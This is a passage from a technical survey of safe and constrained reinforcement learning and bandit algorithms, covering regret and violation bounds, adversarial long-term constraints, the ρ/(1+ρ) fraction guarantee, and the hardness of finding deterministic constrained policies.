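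An earlier method chooses the whole lottery in a single calculation. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues developed it in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) for bandits, decision problems where each round consists of one action. In the version with a fixed list of actions, each action has an unknown average reward and an unknown average cost, both between 0 and 1. Each round, the learner finds the lottery with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost meets the limit. With one limit, at least one of the best lotteries uses no more than two actions, so the calculation is fast.

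However, the best feasible lottery π* may appear to exceed the limit and so fall outside this estimated safe set. Ordinary optimism can then fail, because the learner may settle for a mediocre lottery and never gather the data needed to show that π* is safe.

Pacchiano and colleagues solve this with a mixture that appears only in the proof. Let e be the average margin of error for the actions in π*. With high probability, the pessimistic cost of π* is at most b + 2e, because the estimate may be too high by e and the learner adds another e for safety. A mixture of π* and the known safe action is therefore inside the estimated safe set if π* has weight

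d/(d + 2e)

This dilutes the reward of π*, which we can call r*. To compensate, the learner adds not one but α margins of error to its reward estimates. Even if the estimate is too low by a full margin, the optimistic reward of the mixture is at least

d/(d + 2e) × [r* + (α − 1)e]

Multiplying out shows that this is at least r* whenever

α ≥ 1 + 2r*/d

The margin e cancels, so one value of α works at every stage of learning. Since r* is at most 1, α = 1 + 2/d is enough. The learner picks a lottery whose optimistic reward is at least as high as the mixture's, and so at least r*.

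For example, suppose d = 0.2, e = 0.1 and r* = 0.7. The mixture gives π* a weight of 1/2. With α = 1, we can be sure only that the mixture's optimistic reward is at least 0.35, so a well-known lottery worth 0.5 could beat it. With α = 11, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least 0.85.

The extra optimism makes the learner spend longer on actions that turn out to be poor. With K actions, the regret is of order √(KT)/d. Pacchiano and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(KT) and 1/d², which left a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

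The simulations used four actions with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first action was the known safe one. Over ten runs for each limit, the method stayed within the limit and approached the best reward, and its regret was higher when the limit was lower. But the lowest limit was 0.2, so the action with the highest reward was always feasible by itself, and the simulations didn't test learning when the best policy has to mix actions.

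### Problems with very many states

Methods that keep a separate estimate for every state become impractical when there are too many states to list. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first efficient algorithm for such problems that meets the limit in every episode and has regret of order √T. They assume rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in a known list of features, so the amount of computation depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. For simplicity, they also assume the learner knows the rewards and costs and must learn only the transitions.

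The algorithm favours actions with high scores, rather than drawing at random between a baseline policy and a candidate. An action's score is an optimistic estimate of its reward plus a weight times a pessimistic estimate of its safety. A larger weight generally makes the policy safer and less rewarding. In each episode, the algorithm uses binary search to find a small weight at which the policy passes a pessimistic safety test. If even the largest weight fails, it runs the baseline.

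Such failures happen only while the baseline's own cost is still uncertain. Each run of the baseline reduces that uncertainty, so the number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of T. As in the work of Pacchiano and colleagues, the proof uses a mixture of the baseline and the best policy, but the algorithm does not. Every policy the algorithm runs therefore meets the limit by itself, with high probability. This removes the objection that the draw may select a forbidden policy, although the limit still applies to an average over runs.

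In simulations, the new algorithm never broke the limit, while an earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem did. The new algorithm handles only one limit because its search adjusts a single weight, and it requires every episode to start in the same state.

### Finding a safer baseline first

In all these bounds, d is the slack of the baseline the learner is given, even if other policies have far more slack. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search (MA-OPS), first looks for a safer baseline and then runs S-OPS with it.

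During the search, the learner ignores reward. It uses the lower cost bounds to pick the policy that could have the most slack, and takes that slack as an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest slack that any policy attains. It then uses the upper cost bounds to calculate how much slack the policy certainly has. If this is at least half the optimistic estimate, the policy becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the learner mixes the policy with the old baseline by the usual rule, gathers more data and tries again. If the old baseline already has half the estimated slack, the learner keeps it and ends the search.

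With high probability the new baseline has a slack of at least ρ/2, and every round of the search is safe. The search needs about 1/ρ² runs of the trial policies, because measuring a cost to within ρ takes that many. Over those runs, the possible excesses of order 1/√n add up to about 1/ρ. Dividing by d gives about 1/(dρ) rounds on the old baseline. The total regret is then of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

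With a million rounds, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 2,200, compared with 100,000 for √T/d. These figures leave out factors that depend on the numbers of states and actions, and those factors can be very large. The full bounds for S-OPS and MA-OPS include a term that grows with the cube of the number of states. With 100 states, three actions and the same d, that term alone exceeds the greatest possible regret for the first several hundred million rounds.

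The baseline can be chosen for its slack, even though the best lottery in the fleet example used the cautious policy rather than the safer idle one, because the baseline is needed only temporarily. As the estimates improve, the probability of running the baseline falls and the candidate approaches the best feasible policy, which may itself behave like a lottery between the cautious and moderate policies.

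Zuo and Stradi compare their bound with earlier ones, including those of OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE+ (2025), two algorithms for rewards that follow a fixed distribution. The table adds the result of Kitamura and colleagues and shows only how regret depends on T and the slack, for slacks below 1. Every algorithm in the table stays within the limit in all rounds with high probability.

| Algorithm | Setting | Regret |
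|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | bandits | √T/d |
| OptPess-LP | fixed reward distribution | √T/d + 1/d² |
| DOPE+ | fixed reward distribution | √T/d + 1/d² |
| Kitamura and colleagues | very many states, linear features | √T/d + 1/d² |
| S-OPS, original analysis | rewards may change arbitrarily | √T/d² |
| S-OPS, new analysis | rewards may change arbitrarily | √T/d |
| MA-OPS | rewards may change arbitrarily | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

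### Why both terms are unavoidable

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every round can improve on their bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For each term of the bound, they construct two problems that the learner cannot tell apart quickly enough to do better.

Two problems show why a safe learner can lose reward of order √T/ρ. In both, the limit on expected cost is 1/2, a tempting action earns 1/2 more reward per round than any alternative, and the safest alternative has expected cost 1/2 − ρ. The tempting action's expected cost is exactly 1/2 in the first problem and 1/(8√T) higher in the second, a difference too small to detect reliably in T rounds. To stay within the limit in the second problem, the learner must choose alternatives in a fraction of about 1/(8ρ√T) of rounds. Because it can't reliably tell the problems apart, it must do the same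 in the first, where this is unnecessary and loses reward of order √T/ρ over T rounds. With 10,000 rounds and ρ = 0.1, the tempting action exceeds the limit by 0.00125 in the second problem, so the learner must avoid it in about 1.2% of rounds and loses about 62 in total reward.

The rewards in this example never change, so the factor 1/ρ does not come from letting them change arbitrarily. Kitamura and colleagues had called it an open question whether a safe algorithm could achieve √T without dividing by the slack. The example shows that no safe algorithm can do this for bandits with unknown costs.

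For 1/(dρ), the baseline is worth 0 and has slack d, while two other actions are each worth 1. One of them costs 1/2 − ρ and the other 1/2 + 2ρ, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A lottery that is safe in both cases can give the two actions a combined probability of at most

2d/(ρ + 2d)

With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1/6. Telling the actions apart takes about 1/ρ² trials, and the learner can make only about d/ρ trials per round, so it needs about 1/(dρ) rounds. It loses at least 2/3 in each round because it mostly runs the worthless baseline.

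The 1/d² in the lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues is consistent with this result, because the baseline in their example already has the largest slack, so d equals ρ and 1/(dρ) equals 1/d².

### When the slack is tiny, misjudged or unknown

d can be tiny because the baseline is close to the limit, or because the baseline has plenty of slack but the learner has only a cautious bound on its cost. In the first case, if other policies are much safer, the small slack slows MA-OPS only during the search, not in every later round. If ρ is tiny too, no safe algorithm can learn quickly.

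In that case, the learner can run the baseline and measure it. Pacchiano and colleagues show how to do this when the learner knows that an action is safe but not how far below the limit it is. The learner repeats the action until it has a good enough estimate of this slack, which takes between 8 ln(T²)/δ² and 32 ln(T²)/δ² rounds, where δ is the true slack and T is the total number of rounds. If T is a million and the slack is 0.1, this is about 22,000 to 88,000 rounds. With a slack of 0.01, it would take more than the million rounds available.

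Overestimating the baseline's cost only slows learning, but underestimating it can break the limit. If the true cost exceeds β, the lottery may exceed the limit by up to the difference times the probability of running the baseline. Suppose the cautious plan in the van example really causes 1.5 scrapes a day instead of 1. The expected number on the first day could then be as high as 8/9 × 1.5 + 1/9 × 10 = 2.44. The actual expected number would be 1.5, because the new plan is far safer than the firm has to assume. Assuming the worst about the new plan can therefore hide an error in β, but the guarantee no longer holds. The firm runs the cautious plan often in the early days, so it should compare the results with its assumption.

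If the learner knows no safe policy, it has to accept some violations at first. A second algorithm by Stradi and colleagues finds a baseline using two opposing learning procedures: one looks for policies with low cost, and the other puts more weight on whichever limit those policies break most. The search stops when the average cost is below every limit by more than the statistical error. The baseline is a lottery with equal weights on all the policies tried, so its slack is the average of theirs. The learner then runs S-OPS with this baseline. The total violation is at most of order 1/ρ⁴, however long learning continues. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar guarantee: policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability every later one is safe.

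A learner can also allow small violations throughout. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks over time. The total violation hardly grows with T, but the regret is of order T^(5/6). Ignoring other factors, that is 100,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

Stradi and colleagues give a third algorithm for problems where some policy meets the limit but perhaps none has any slack, so mixing may not help. It runs the optimistic candidates without mixing in a baseline, and both its regret and its total violation are of order √T. The average violation per round therefore approaches zero as T grows, but early rounds can far exceed the limit. All of these guarantees assume that costs follow a fixed distribution, because past data cannot bound a policy's cost if costs change unpredictably.

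## Constraints that change unpredictably: what fraction of the optimum can be guaranteed

If a firm has no model of how roads and traffic may change, it can only aim to keep its total cost over a long period close to the total allowed, rather than stay within the limit every day. Even with this weaker aim, no learner can guarantee nearly as much utility as the best policy in hindsight. A learner can guarantee a certain fraction of that utility, and the fraction comes from the interpolation bound.

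### The repeated problem

In each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action, or a lottery over actions, and then finds out the reward, which is between 0 and 1, and the cost, which is between −1 and 1. Costs are measured relative to the limit, so b is 0. A cost of 0.3 exceeds the limit by 0.3, and a cost of −0.3 leaves 0.3 unused. Nothing is assumed about how rewards and costs arise, so they are modeled as the choices of an adversary who sets both in every round, knowing what the learner has done so far but not what it is about to do. Each round is complete in itself, so a fresh draw in every round doesn't cause the problem it caused for the van at the river.

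The violation is the sum of the learner's costs over the T rounds, so safe rounds can make up for unsafe ones. The regret, as before, compares the learner with the best feasible choice in hindsight, which here is the best fixed lottery whose costs over those rounds add up to at most zero. Ideally both would grow more slowly than T.

In 2009 Shie Mannor, John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu proved that when constraints change unpredictably, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and total constraint violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. According to *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022), this is true even when rewards and costs are linear.

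For example, suppose a delivery firm allows itself an average of one accident a week for 100 weeks, and each week's cost is the number of accidents minus one. Its slow plan earns nothing and causes one accident a week, for a cost of 0. For the first 50 weeks, its fast plan earns 1 a week and causes two accidents a week, for a cost of 1. After that, if the roads improve, the fast plan causes no accidents but earns nothing. If they don't improve, it continues to earn 1 and cause two accidents a week.

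If the roads improve, running the fast plan throughout earns 50 and has a total cost of 50 − 50 = 0, so it is feasible. If they don't, every week on the fast plan adds an accident that the firm can never offset. The firm cannot tell during the first 50 weeks which will happen. To guarantee a small violation, it must hardly use the fast plan in those weeks, and if the roads then improve, it has earned almost nothing instead of 50. A longer period doesn't help, because the loss grows in proportion to its length.

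### Where the fraction comes from

The slow plan in this example has no slack. Suppose instead that some lottery has a cost of at most −ρ in every round, whatever the adversary does, and let ρ be the largest number for which this is true. Now mix that safe lottery with any other lottery π*. No cost can exceed 1, so the slack is ρ and the worst excess is 1. The interpolation bound then allows π* a weight of

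ρ/(1 + ρ)

in every round. Rewards are never negative, so the mixture earns at least this fraction of what π* earns. The learner cannot work out this mixture in advance, because the best π* depends on the future. But the mixture meets the limit in every round, so its total cost cannot go wrong later, as the fast plan's can. This makes it possible for a learner to do almost as well as the mixture without knowing what it is.

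A pure budget gives a better fraction. Suppose an advertiser bids for advertising slots, can spend between 0 and 1 on each, and has an average budget of ρ per slot. The cost is the amount spent minus ρ. Buying nothing has a slack of ρ, but the worst excess is now only 1 − ρ, so the weight on π* can be

ρ/(ρ + 1 − ρ) = ρ

| Slack or budget per round, ρ | Fraction for general costs, ρ/(1 + ρ) | Fraction for a pure budget, ρ |
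|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

An advertiser with a budget of 1 per slot can afford everything and loses nothing, but with general costs even a slack of 1 guarantees only half the optimum, because one bad round can use up everything one safe round saves. Castiglioni and colleagues reconcile the two formulas by dividing the advertiser's costs by 1 − ρ, which makes the worst excess 1. A budget of 0.5 then becomes a slack of 1, and both formulas give one half. Papers on budgets often state the guarantee as a competitive ratio, 1/ρ, which is 10 for a budget of 0.1.

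General costs are common in advertising too. Some advertisers want a minimum average return per dollar over a campaign, so a bargain in one auction can make up for a poor purchase in another. Buying nothing creates slack under a budget, but not under this kind of limit.

### A reward player and a price player

Castiglioni and colleagues gave the first algorithm that achieves ρ/(1 + ρ) for general costs. It runs two standard learning methods against each other, each with vanishing average regret against any fixed choice it could have made.

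- The reward player chooses the action. Its score is the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the current price.
- The price player chooses λ. Its score is λ times the cost, so it does well by charging a high price when the reward player breaks the limit.

When there are several constraints, each has its own Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm needs a known lower bound on ρ. It sets r to half of that bound and caps the sum of the multipliers at 1/r.

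The two players continue until the violation reaches the most that can be removed in the remaining rounds at a rate of r per round, give or take an allowance of order √T/r. A recovery phase then begins, in which the reward player ignores rewards and only tries to lower the costs. For example, if r is 0.25 and 4,000 rounds remain, recovery starts once the violation reaches about 1,000. The safe lottery has a slack of at least 0.5, so recovery needs fewer rounds than remain.

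The recovery phase doesn't reduce the guarantee, even if it earns nothing. Suppose the phase starts with n rounds left, when the violation is about rn.

1. A price fixed at 1/r from the start would have charged the reward player about n in total. The price player has little regret, so it charged almost that much.
2. The reward player also has little regret, so even after these charges it did almost as well as the safe mixture would have done. The mixture never has a positive cost, so it would never have paid a charge.
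3. Before charges, the reward player therefore earned about n more than the mixture.

No policy can earn more than n in the last n rounds, so the surplus covers the whole recovery phase. The total reward is at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimum, minus an error of order √T/r, and the final violation is of the same order. The theorem requires the known bound on ρ to be at least 2/T^(1/4), which is 0.063 for a million rounds.

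If costs come from a fixed distribution, the same algorithm has regret of order √T against the full optimum, even if rewards change arbitrarily. It doesn't need to know which kind of environment it is in, and is called a best-of-both-worlds algorithm. When rewards also come from a fixed distribution, with high probability the recovery phase never starts. This matters to advertisers because recovery under a budget means bidding zero for the rest of the campaign.

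### Learning without knowing the slack

A learner can estimate ρ in the first √T rounds if costs come from a fixed distribution, but not if they change arbitrarily, because a large slack early on may shrink later. Without a bound on ρ, the learner doesn't know where to cap the Lagrange multiplier or when to start recovering.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, show that two players with low regret are not enough in that case. In an example based on theirs, there are 300 rounds, and a safe action always earns 0 and has a cost of −0.5. Action A earns 1 in each of the first 100 rounds, action B earns 1 in each of the next 100, and neither has any cost in those 200 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, both earn 0 and have a cost of 0.5.

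Suppose the reward player picks A for 100 rounds and then B for 200, while the price is 0 for 200 rounds and then 2. The reward player earns 200 and is charged 2 × 0.5 × 100 = 100, for a score of 100. The safe action would also have scored 100, all from refunds in the last 100 rounds, and A or B alone would have scored 0. The reward player therefore has no regret, because its early gains offset its later losses. The other player has no regret either, but the violation is 50 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

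The remedy is to require the reward player to have low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. In the last 100 rounds, B scores −1 per round and the safe action scores +1, so the reward player has to switch. The price player can then use the usual Lagrange multiplier update without a cap. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total price never exceeds 13m/ρ, where m is the number of limits. Once prices are that high, the refund for safe behaviour is larger than any reward, so a reward player that adapts quickly must cut its costs, and prices fall again.

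The algorithm guarantees ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward that the best action would earn if there were no cost limit. This benchmark is stronger than the best feasible lottery, but the same fraction holds because the interpolation argument doesn't depend on π* being feasible. The learner needs to observe only the reward and cost of the action it takes.

However, the error term is large, of order m²√(KT)/ρ² for K actions. With one limit, four actions and a slack of 0.1, the bound guarantees nothing until about five million rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

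### Why no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction

Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that ρ/(1 + ρ) is the best possible fraction when the violation must grow more slowly than T. The inequality in the printed theorem seems to be reversed, but the intended direction is clear from the text and the proof. Their proof uses two cases that look identical for the first half of the rounds, much like the roads example.

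Suppose the slow plan now causes only half an accident a week, giving it a slack of 0.5. The fast plan is unchanged. If the roads improve after week 50, the slow plan keeps its slack. If they don't, the slow plan's slack also falls almost to zero, and nothing the firm does in the second half can offset an earlier excess.

Let N be the expected number of weeks that the firm spends on the fast plan in the first half. The violation at that point is

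N − 0.5 × (50 − N)

In case the roads fail to improve, the firm has to keep this close to zero, so N can be at most about 50/3, or 16.7. If the roads do improve, the firm earns 16.7 in total, while the fast plan is worth 50. That is exactly one third, which is ρ/(1 + ρ) for a slack of 0.5. With a general slack and T weeks, the same calculation gives

N ≤ ρ/(1 + ρ) × T/2

compared with a best value of T/2. If the roads improve, the fast plan has a total cost of zero. The limit on the fraction therefore applies whether the benchmark is the best feasible lottery or the best action with no limit.

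The proof relies on the learner not knowing ρ, because the slack is 0.5 in one case and almost zero in the other. If the firm knew that the slow plan would keep a slack of 0.5 throughout, it could use the fast plan for 33 weeks in the first half and offset the excess later. The two cases would then allow a fraction of two thirds, so they do not rule out a better guarantee, relative to the best feasible lottery, for a learner that knows its slack.

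Knowing the rewards and costs in advance doesn't let the firm guarantee a larger fraction of what the best action would earn with no limit. If the fast plan always earns 1 and costs 1, and the firm knows this, its best lottery still gives the fast plan a weight of only ρ/(1 + ρ). All of the lost reward here comes from the limit rather than from unpredictability.

### What the fraction is a fraction of

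To interpret a guarantee of one third, we need to know which benchmark it is a fraction of. The table gives the values of four benchmarks over the 100 weeks, for a slow plan that starts with a slack of 0.5. If the roads don't improve, that slack drops to zero after week 50.

| Benchmark | Value if the roads improve | Value if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed lottery that meets the limit every week | 16.7 | 0 |
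| Best fixed lottery that meets the limit in total | 50 | 20 |
| Best sequence of plans that meets the limit in total | 50 | 25 |
| Best single plan with no limit | 50 | 100 |

A learner can fully match the benchmark in the top row. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) proves this for problems where the learner chooses from a convex set and sees the complete reward and cost functions after each round. The regret is of order √T and the violation is of order √T log T, even if safe rounds cannot make up for unsafe ones. The result needs no slack because the benchmark never exceeds the limit, so there is no excess to dilute. Earlier work had already achieved similar bounds for costs that change arbitrarily. The new algorithm also handles costs drawn from a fixed distribution, where the benchmark has to meet the limit only on average.

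When no policy has any slack, matching this benchmark may guarantee no reward. In the first version of the road example, the slow plan is the only choice that meets the limit every week, so a firm that earns nothing has no regret. With slack, the safe mixture that gives the fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) meets the limit in every round, so it is one of the lotteries that the benchmark allows. A learner that chooses lotteries and matches the benchmark therefore gets at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without the limit, even if it doesn't know ρ. But it has to see the rewards and costs of all the actions, including those it did not take.

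For Markov decision processes, where each round is an episode of several steps, an earlier algorithm guaranteed a fraction of order ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of the best policy that is feasible in hindsight. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, guarantee ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of the best unconstrained policy. Their algorithm uses no Lagrange multipliers. It searches among policies that appear safe under a running estimate of the costs, and it gives recent observations more weight when violations build up. The violation is of order √T even if no policy has slack.

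The better benchmark comes with a stricter definition of ρ, which is now the slack at the worst step the safe policy might take in any episode. A route with ten steps could have plenty of slack overall but none at a single junction. If every other route also has a step with no slack, ρ is zero and so is the guaranteed fraction. The same formula can therefore give a smaller fraction than under the older definition, and the two guarantees are hard to rank in general.

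### When the learner sees each round before acting

The benchmark can even choose a different action in every round if the learner sees the current round's rewards and costs before acting. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting, which could describe an online seller who sees each request and the cost of fulfilling it, but not future requests. The paper's algorithm gets ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of the best feasible sequence of actions in hindsight, again without needing ρ as an input. It stays within budgets by stopping spending just before they run out, and it exceeds other limits by a total of order √T.

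The proof interpolates in each round, mixing the action from the best sequence with the safest action available then. Since the safest action may change between rounds, ρ can be larger than the slack of any fixed lottery.

General limits are difficult because the action with the most slack on one limit may break another. Under budgets alone, doing nothing gives the most slack on every budget at once, so high prices always push the learner towards it. Suppose there are two general limits, each with a price of 20, and the safest action has a slack of 0.1 on both. This slack adds 2 × 20 × 0.1 = 4 to the action's score, so even with the maximum reward of 1 it scores only 5. Another action earns 1, exceeds one limit by 0.2 and stays below the other by 1, so it scores 1 − 4 + 20 = 17. The algorithm prefers this second action even though it breaks a limit and prices are already high.

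If that continues, the multiplier on the broken limit rises and the other multiplier falls, so the action becomes less attractive. Chiefari and colleagues prove that this happens soon enough to keep the sum of the multipliers below 14M/ρ with high probability, where M is the total number of budgets and other limits.

### When costs change only a little

An adversary who can change everything is a pessimistic model of most roads and markets. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms guarantee the full optimum if costs come from a fixed distribution, but only a fraction of it if the distribution changes at all. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, close much of this gap with a guarantee that weakens gradually as costs depart from a fixed distribution.

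The corruption C measures how much the expected costs change. For one constraint, the true expected costs in each round are compared with a fixed list of expected costs, one for each action, chosen to fit all the rounds best. C is the sum of the absolute differences over all actions and rounds. It is zero if the expected costs never change and can be of order T if they change freely. If the only change is that one action costs 1 more than usual in 1,000 rounds out of a million, C is 1,000.

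The benchmark is the full value of the best fixed lottery that meets the limits in total. If the learner sees the costs of all actions after each round, its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, plus at most

(2C/ρ) log₂ T

The extra term is another use of the interpolation bound. After t rounds, corruption can make the benchmark lottery look up to 2C/t more costly than it is over the whole period, on top of ordinary statistical error. The safe lottery still appears to have a slack of ρ. A mixture that gives the benchmark lottery a weight of

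ρ/(ρ + 2C/t)

therefore looks safe to the learner, and it loses at most 2C/(ρt) in that round. Adding this up over all rounds gives a total of order (C/ρ) log T. The violation is of order √T + C, again up to logarithms, and safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones.

With a million rounds, a slack of 0.5 and C = 1,000, the corruption adds at most about 80,000 to the regret, whereas a guarantee of one third of the optimum would allow a loss of up to 667,000. But the bound on the added regret grows in proportion to C and reaches a million at C = 12,500, which is more than any learner could lose. For larger changes, only the fractional guarantee still limits the loss.

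The guarantee is also much weaker if the learner sees only the cost of the action it took. It then has to try every action about √T times at the start, and the part of the bound due to corruption rises to (2C/ρ)√T. In the same example that is four million, so the bound is vacuous. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra loss is unavoidable in this case, even when C is only of order √T.

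## Approximation when lotteries are barred or utility is not concave

Interpolation requires a random draw, which an operator may have good reasons to forbid. An inspector who finds the moderate plan running in March cannot tell from the vans whether the firm chose it by flipping a fair coin in January or because it was faster. Two neighbourhoods with equal claims to safety may get different risks. Someone who chooses only once, such as a government siting a dam, has no later draws to offset a bad one. A public draw with fair odds would solve the inspector's problem and reduce the unfairness to the neighbourhoods, but it would not help someone who chooses only once.

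McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier for several agents to coordinate. This is mainly an argument against randomizing during a journey. A car that chooses its whole plan at random before setting out is afterwards as predictable as one that follows a deterministic policy, provided that others learn which plan it chose.

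Without lotteries, the delivery fleet gets 40 instead of 60. The loss can be nearly total. If the firm had only the idle policy and one worth 100 with 2.1 expected accidents, the best lottery within the limit of two would be worth about 95, but the only single policy within the limit would be the idle one, which is worth nothing.

### Choosing without chance is a knapsack problem

Suppose a firm can add an express service on any of four routes. Each service adds value and expected accidents, and the firm allows two extra accidents in total.

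| Route | Value | Expected accidents | Value per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| East | 40 | 0.8 | 50 |
| South | 44 | 1.1 | 40 |
| West | 15 | 0.5 | 30 |

If the firm may randomise, it adds services in order of value per accident until the budget runs out. North and East use 1.3 accidents. The remaining 0.7 allows South to run with probability 7/11, which brings the total value to 30 + 40 + 28 = 98. Only South is randomised, consistent with the earlier result that one limit requires a lottery over at most two deterministic policies.

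If the firm may not randomise, it must find the best set of routes that fits the budget. In this example, the best set is North, East and West, worth 85 with 1.8 accidents. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. It is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that seem intractable. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, writes the knapsack problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Each item is a state, and the agent takes or leaves it before the process moves to the next item. A general method for finding the best deterministic policy would therefore solve every knapsack problem.

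A good approximation is easy to find, however. The firm can take the randomised solution and either drop the route that depends on a lottery or run that route alone. In the example, dropping South leaves 70 and running South alone gives 44. The randomised solution contains all of the first option and part of the second, so it is worth at most their sum. The better option is therefore worth at least half as much as the randomised solution, as long as each route fits the budget by itself.

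In general, no rule can guarantee more than half the value that randomising gives. If there were only two routes, each with 1.01 accidents and a value of 50.5, randomising would give 100, but without a lottery the firm could run only one of them, for 50.5. The guarantee doesn't apply to the fleet's choice between cautious and moderate, because moderate alone breaks the limit.

### Many independent decisions

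Barring lotteries matters less when a firm makes many separate decisions under a shared limit. Suppose the firm has n depots, each with the fleet's four policies, and allows an average of two expected accidents per depot. If n is even, the firm can split the depots equally between moderate and cautious, as in the earlier example with 100 depots, and lose nothing, while if n is odd, it loses exactly 20.

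| Depots | Best value with lotteries | Best value without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| 3 | 180 | 160 | 11% |
| 11 | 660 | 640 | 3% |
| 101 | 6,060 | 6,040 | 0.3% |

This is an instance of the Shapley–Folkman lemma. Each depot has a set of attainable pairs of accidents and value, and these sets have gaps that only lotteries can fill. The lemma implies that the firm can reach any total that lotteries allow by randomising at no more than two depots, however many depots there are. For a total on the frontier, one depot is enough. The firm can then give that depot the safer of its two policies, which keeps total accidents within the limit and loses at most the difference in value at one depot. As n grows, this loss stays fixed while the total value rises.

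The argument requires the total cost and total value to be sums over the individual decisions. It doesn't apply to the van at the river, because the value of going left at the second stage depends on the choice at the first.

### Hardness for constrained Markov decision processes

In 2000 Eugene Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost is NP-hard. His proof used Hamiltonian cycles, tours that visit every place exactly once and return to the start. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) also uses them to show that finding a memoryless deterministic policy with an exact value is hard. It also proves that deciding whether a constrained process has a suitable deterministic policy is NP-hard for both finite and infinite horizons.

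For example, suppose a van starts at its home depot and earns 1 each time it is there, with γ = 0.9. If it follows fixed roads and always makes the same choice in the same place, it ends up repeating a loop. A loop through four depots, including home, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.91, and a loop through three is worth 3.69. On a map with four depots, finding such a policy with exactly the value of the four-depot loop therefore means finding a full tour. A lottery can reach the same value without a full tour by mixing the three-depot loop with a route that never returns home, which is worth 1.

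With two limits, finding any feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard because it can require solving a knapsack problem. In the four-route example, this happens when the firm requires at most two extra accidents and a value of at least 85.

With one limit, McMahan's 2024 method finds a deterministic policy that respects the limit exactly and is worth at most ε less than the best one. It turns the problem around and looks for the cheapest policy that meets a given demand for value:

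1. The agent starts with a demand for the total value it must achieve.
2. In each state, it picks an action and sets a new demand for each state that might come next. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands must at least equal the current demand.
3. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm finds the cheapest such choice for every state and demand.

Choosing new demands is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds the demands down to a grid. Rounding can lose a little value but never adds cost, so the policy stays within the limit. The agent must remember its current demand because it may need to act differently in the same state under different demands.

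The running time is polynomial but grows steeply. For ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations before constant factors. The method is therefore mainly a proof that close approximation is possible in principle.

### What a bicriteria guarantee promises

An algorithm with an (α, β) bicriteria guarantee returns a policy with

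U ≥ U* − α and C ≤ b + β

where U* is the best utility within the original limit, or correctly reports that no policy is feasible. McMahan's 2025 method achieves (0, ε). It gives up no utility compared with the best policy within the limit, but it may exceed the limit by ε. The agent now carries a budget instead of a demand for value, and the algorithm rounds the budgets up.

This covers several limits at once, including limits of different kinds.

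| Kind of limit | Original requirement | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average total is at most b | average total is at most b + ε |
| Almost sure | total never exceeds b | total never exceeds b + ε |
| Chance | total exceeds b with probability at most p | total exceeds b + ε with probability at most p + ε |

Each kind also has an anytime version, which applies to the cost accumulated by every step, not just the final total. The number of limits must stay small because each extra one multiplies the bound on running time by H⁶S⁴ and by the cube of the cost range divided by ε, where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. If the number of limits grows as a power of the problem's size, even finding a policy that exceeds no limit by more than ε is NP-hard.

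An operator who cannot accept the excess might lower the limit by ε before running the method. This reduces the value only slightly with lotteries, but can reduce it a lot without them because the frontier has jumps. For the fleet, with a limit of three accidents and an ε of 0.1, the method guarantees a value of 80 with at most 3.1 accidents. Lowering the limit to 2.9 cuts the guaranteed value to 40, compared with 78 if lotteries are allowed.

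Memory can also make a hard problem tractable. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the policy can reach. If the history includes the result of the fleet's coin toss, this limit rules out the lottery, because expected accidents exceed two once the coin has selected moderate.

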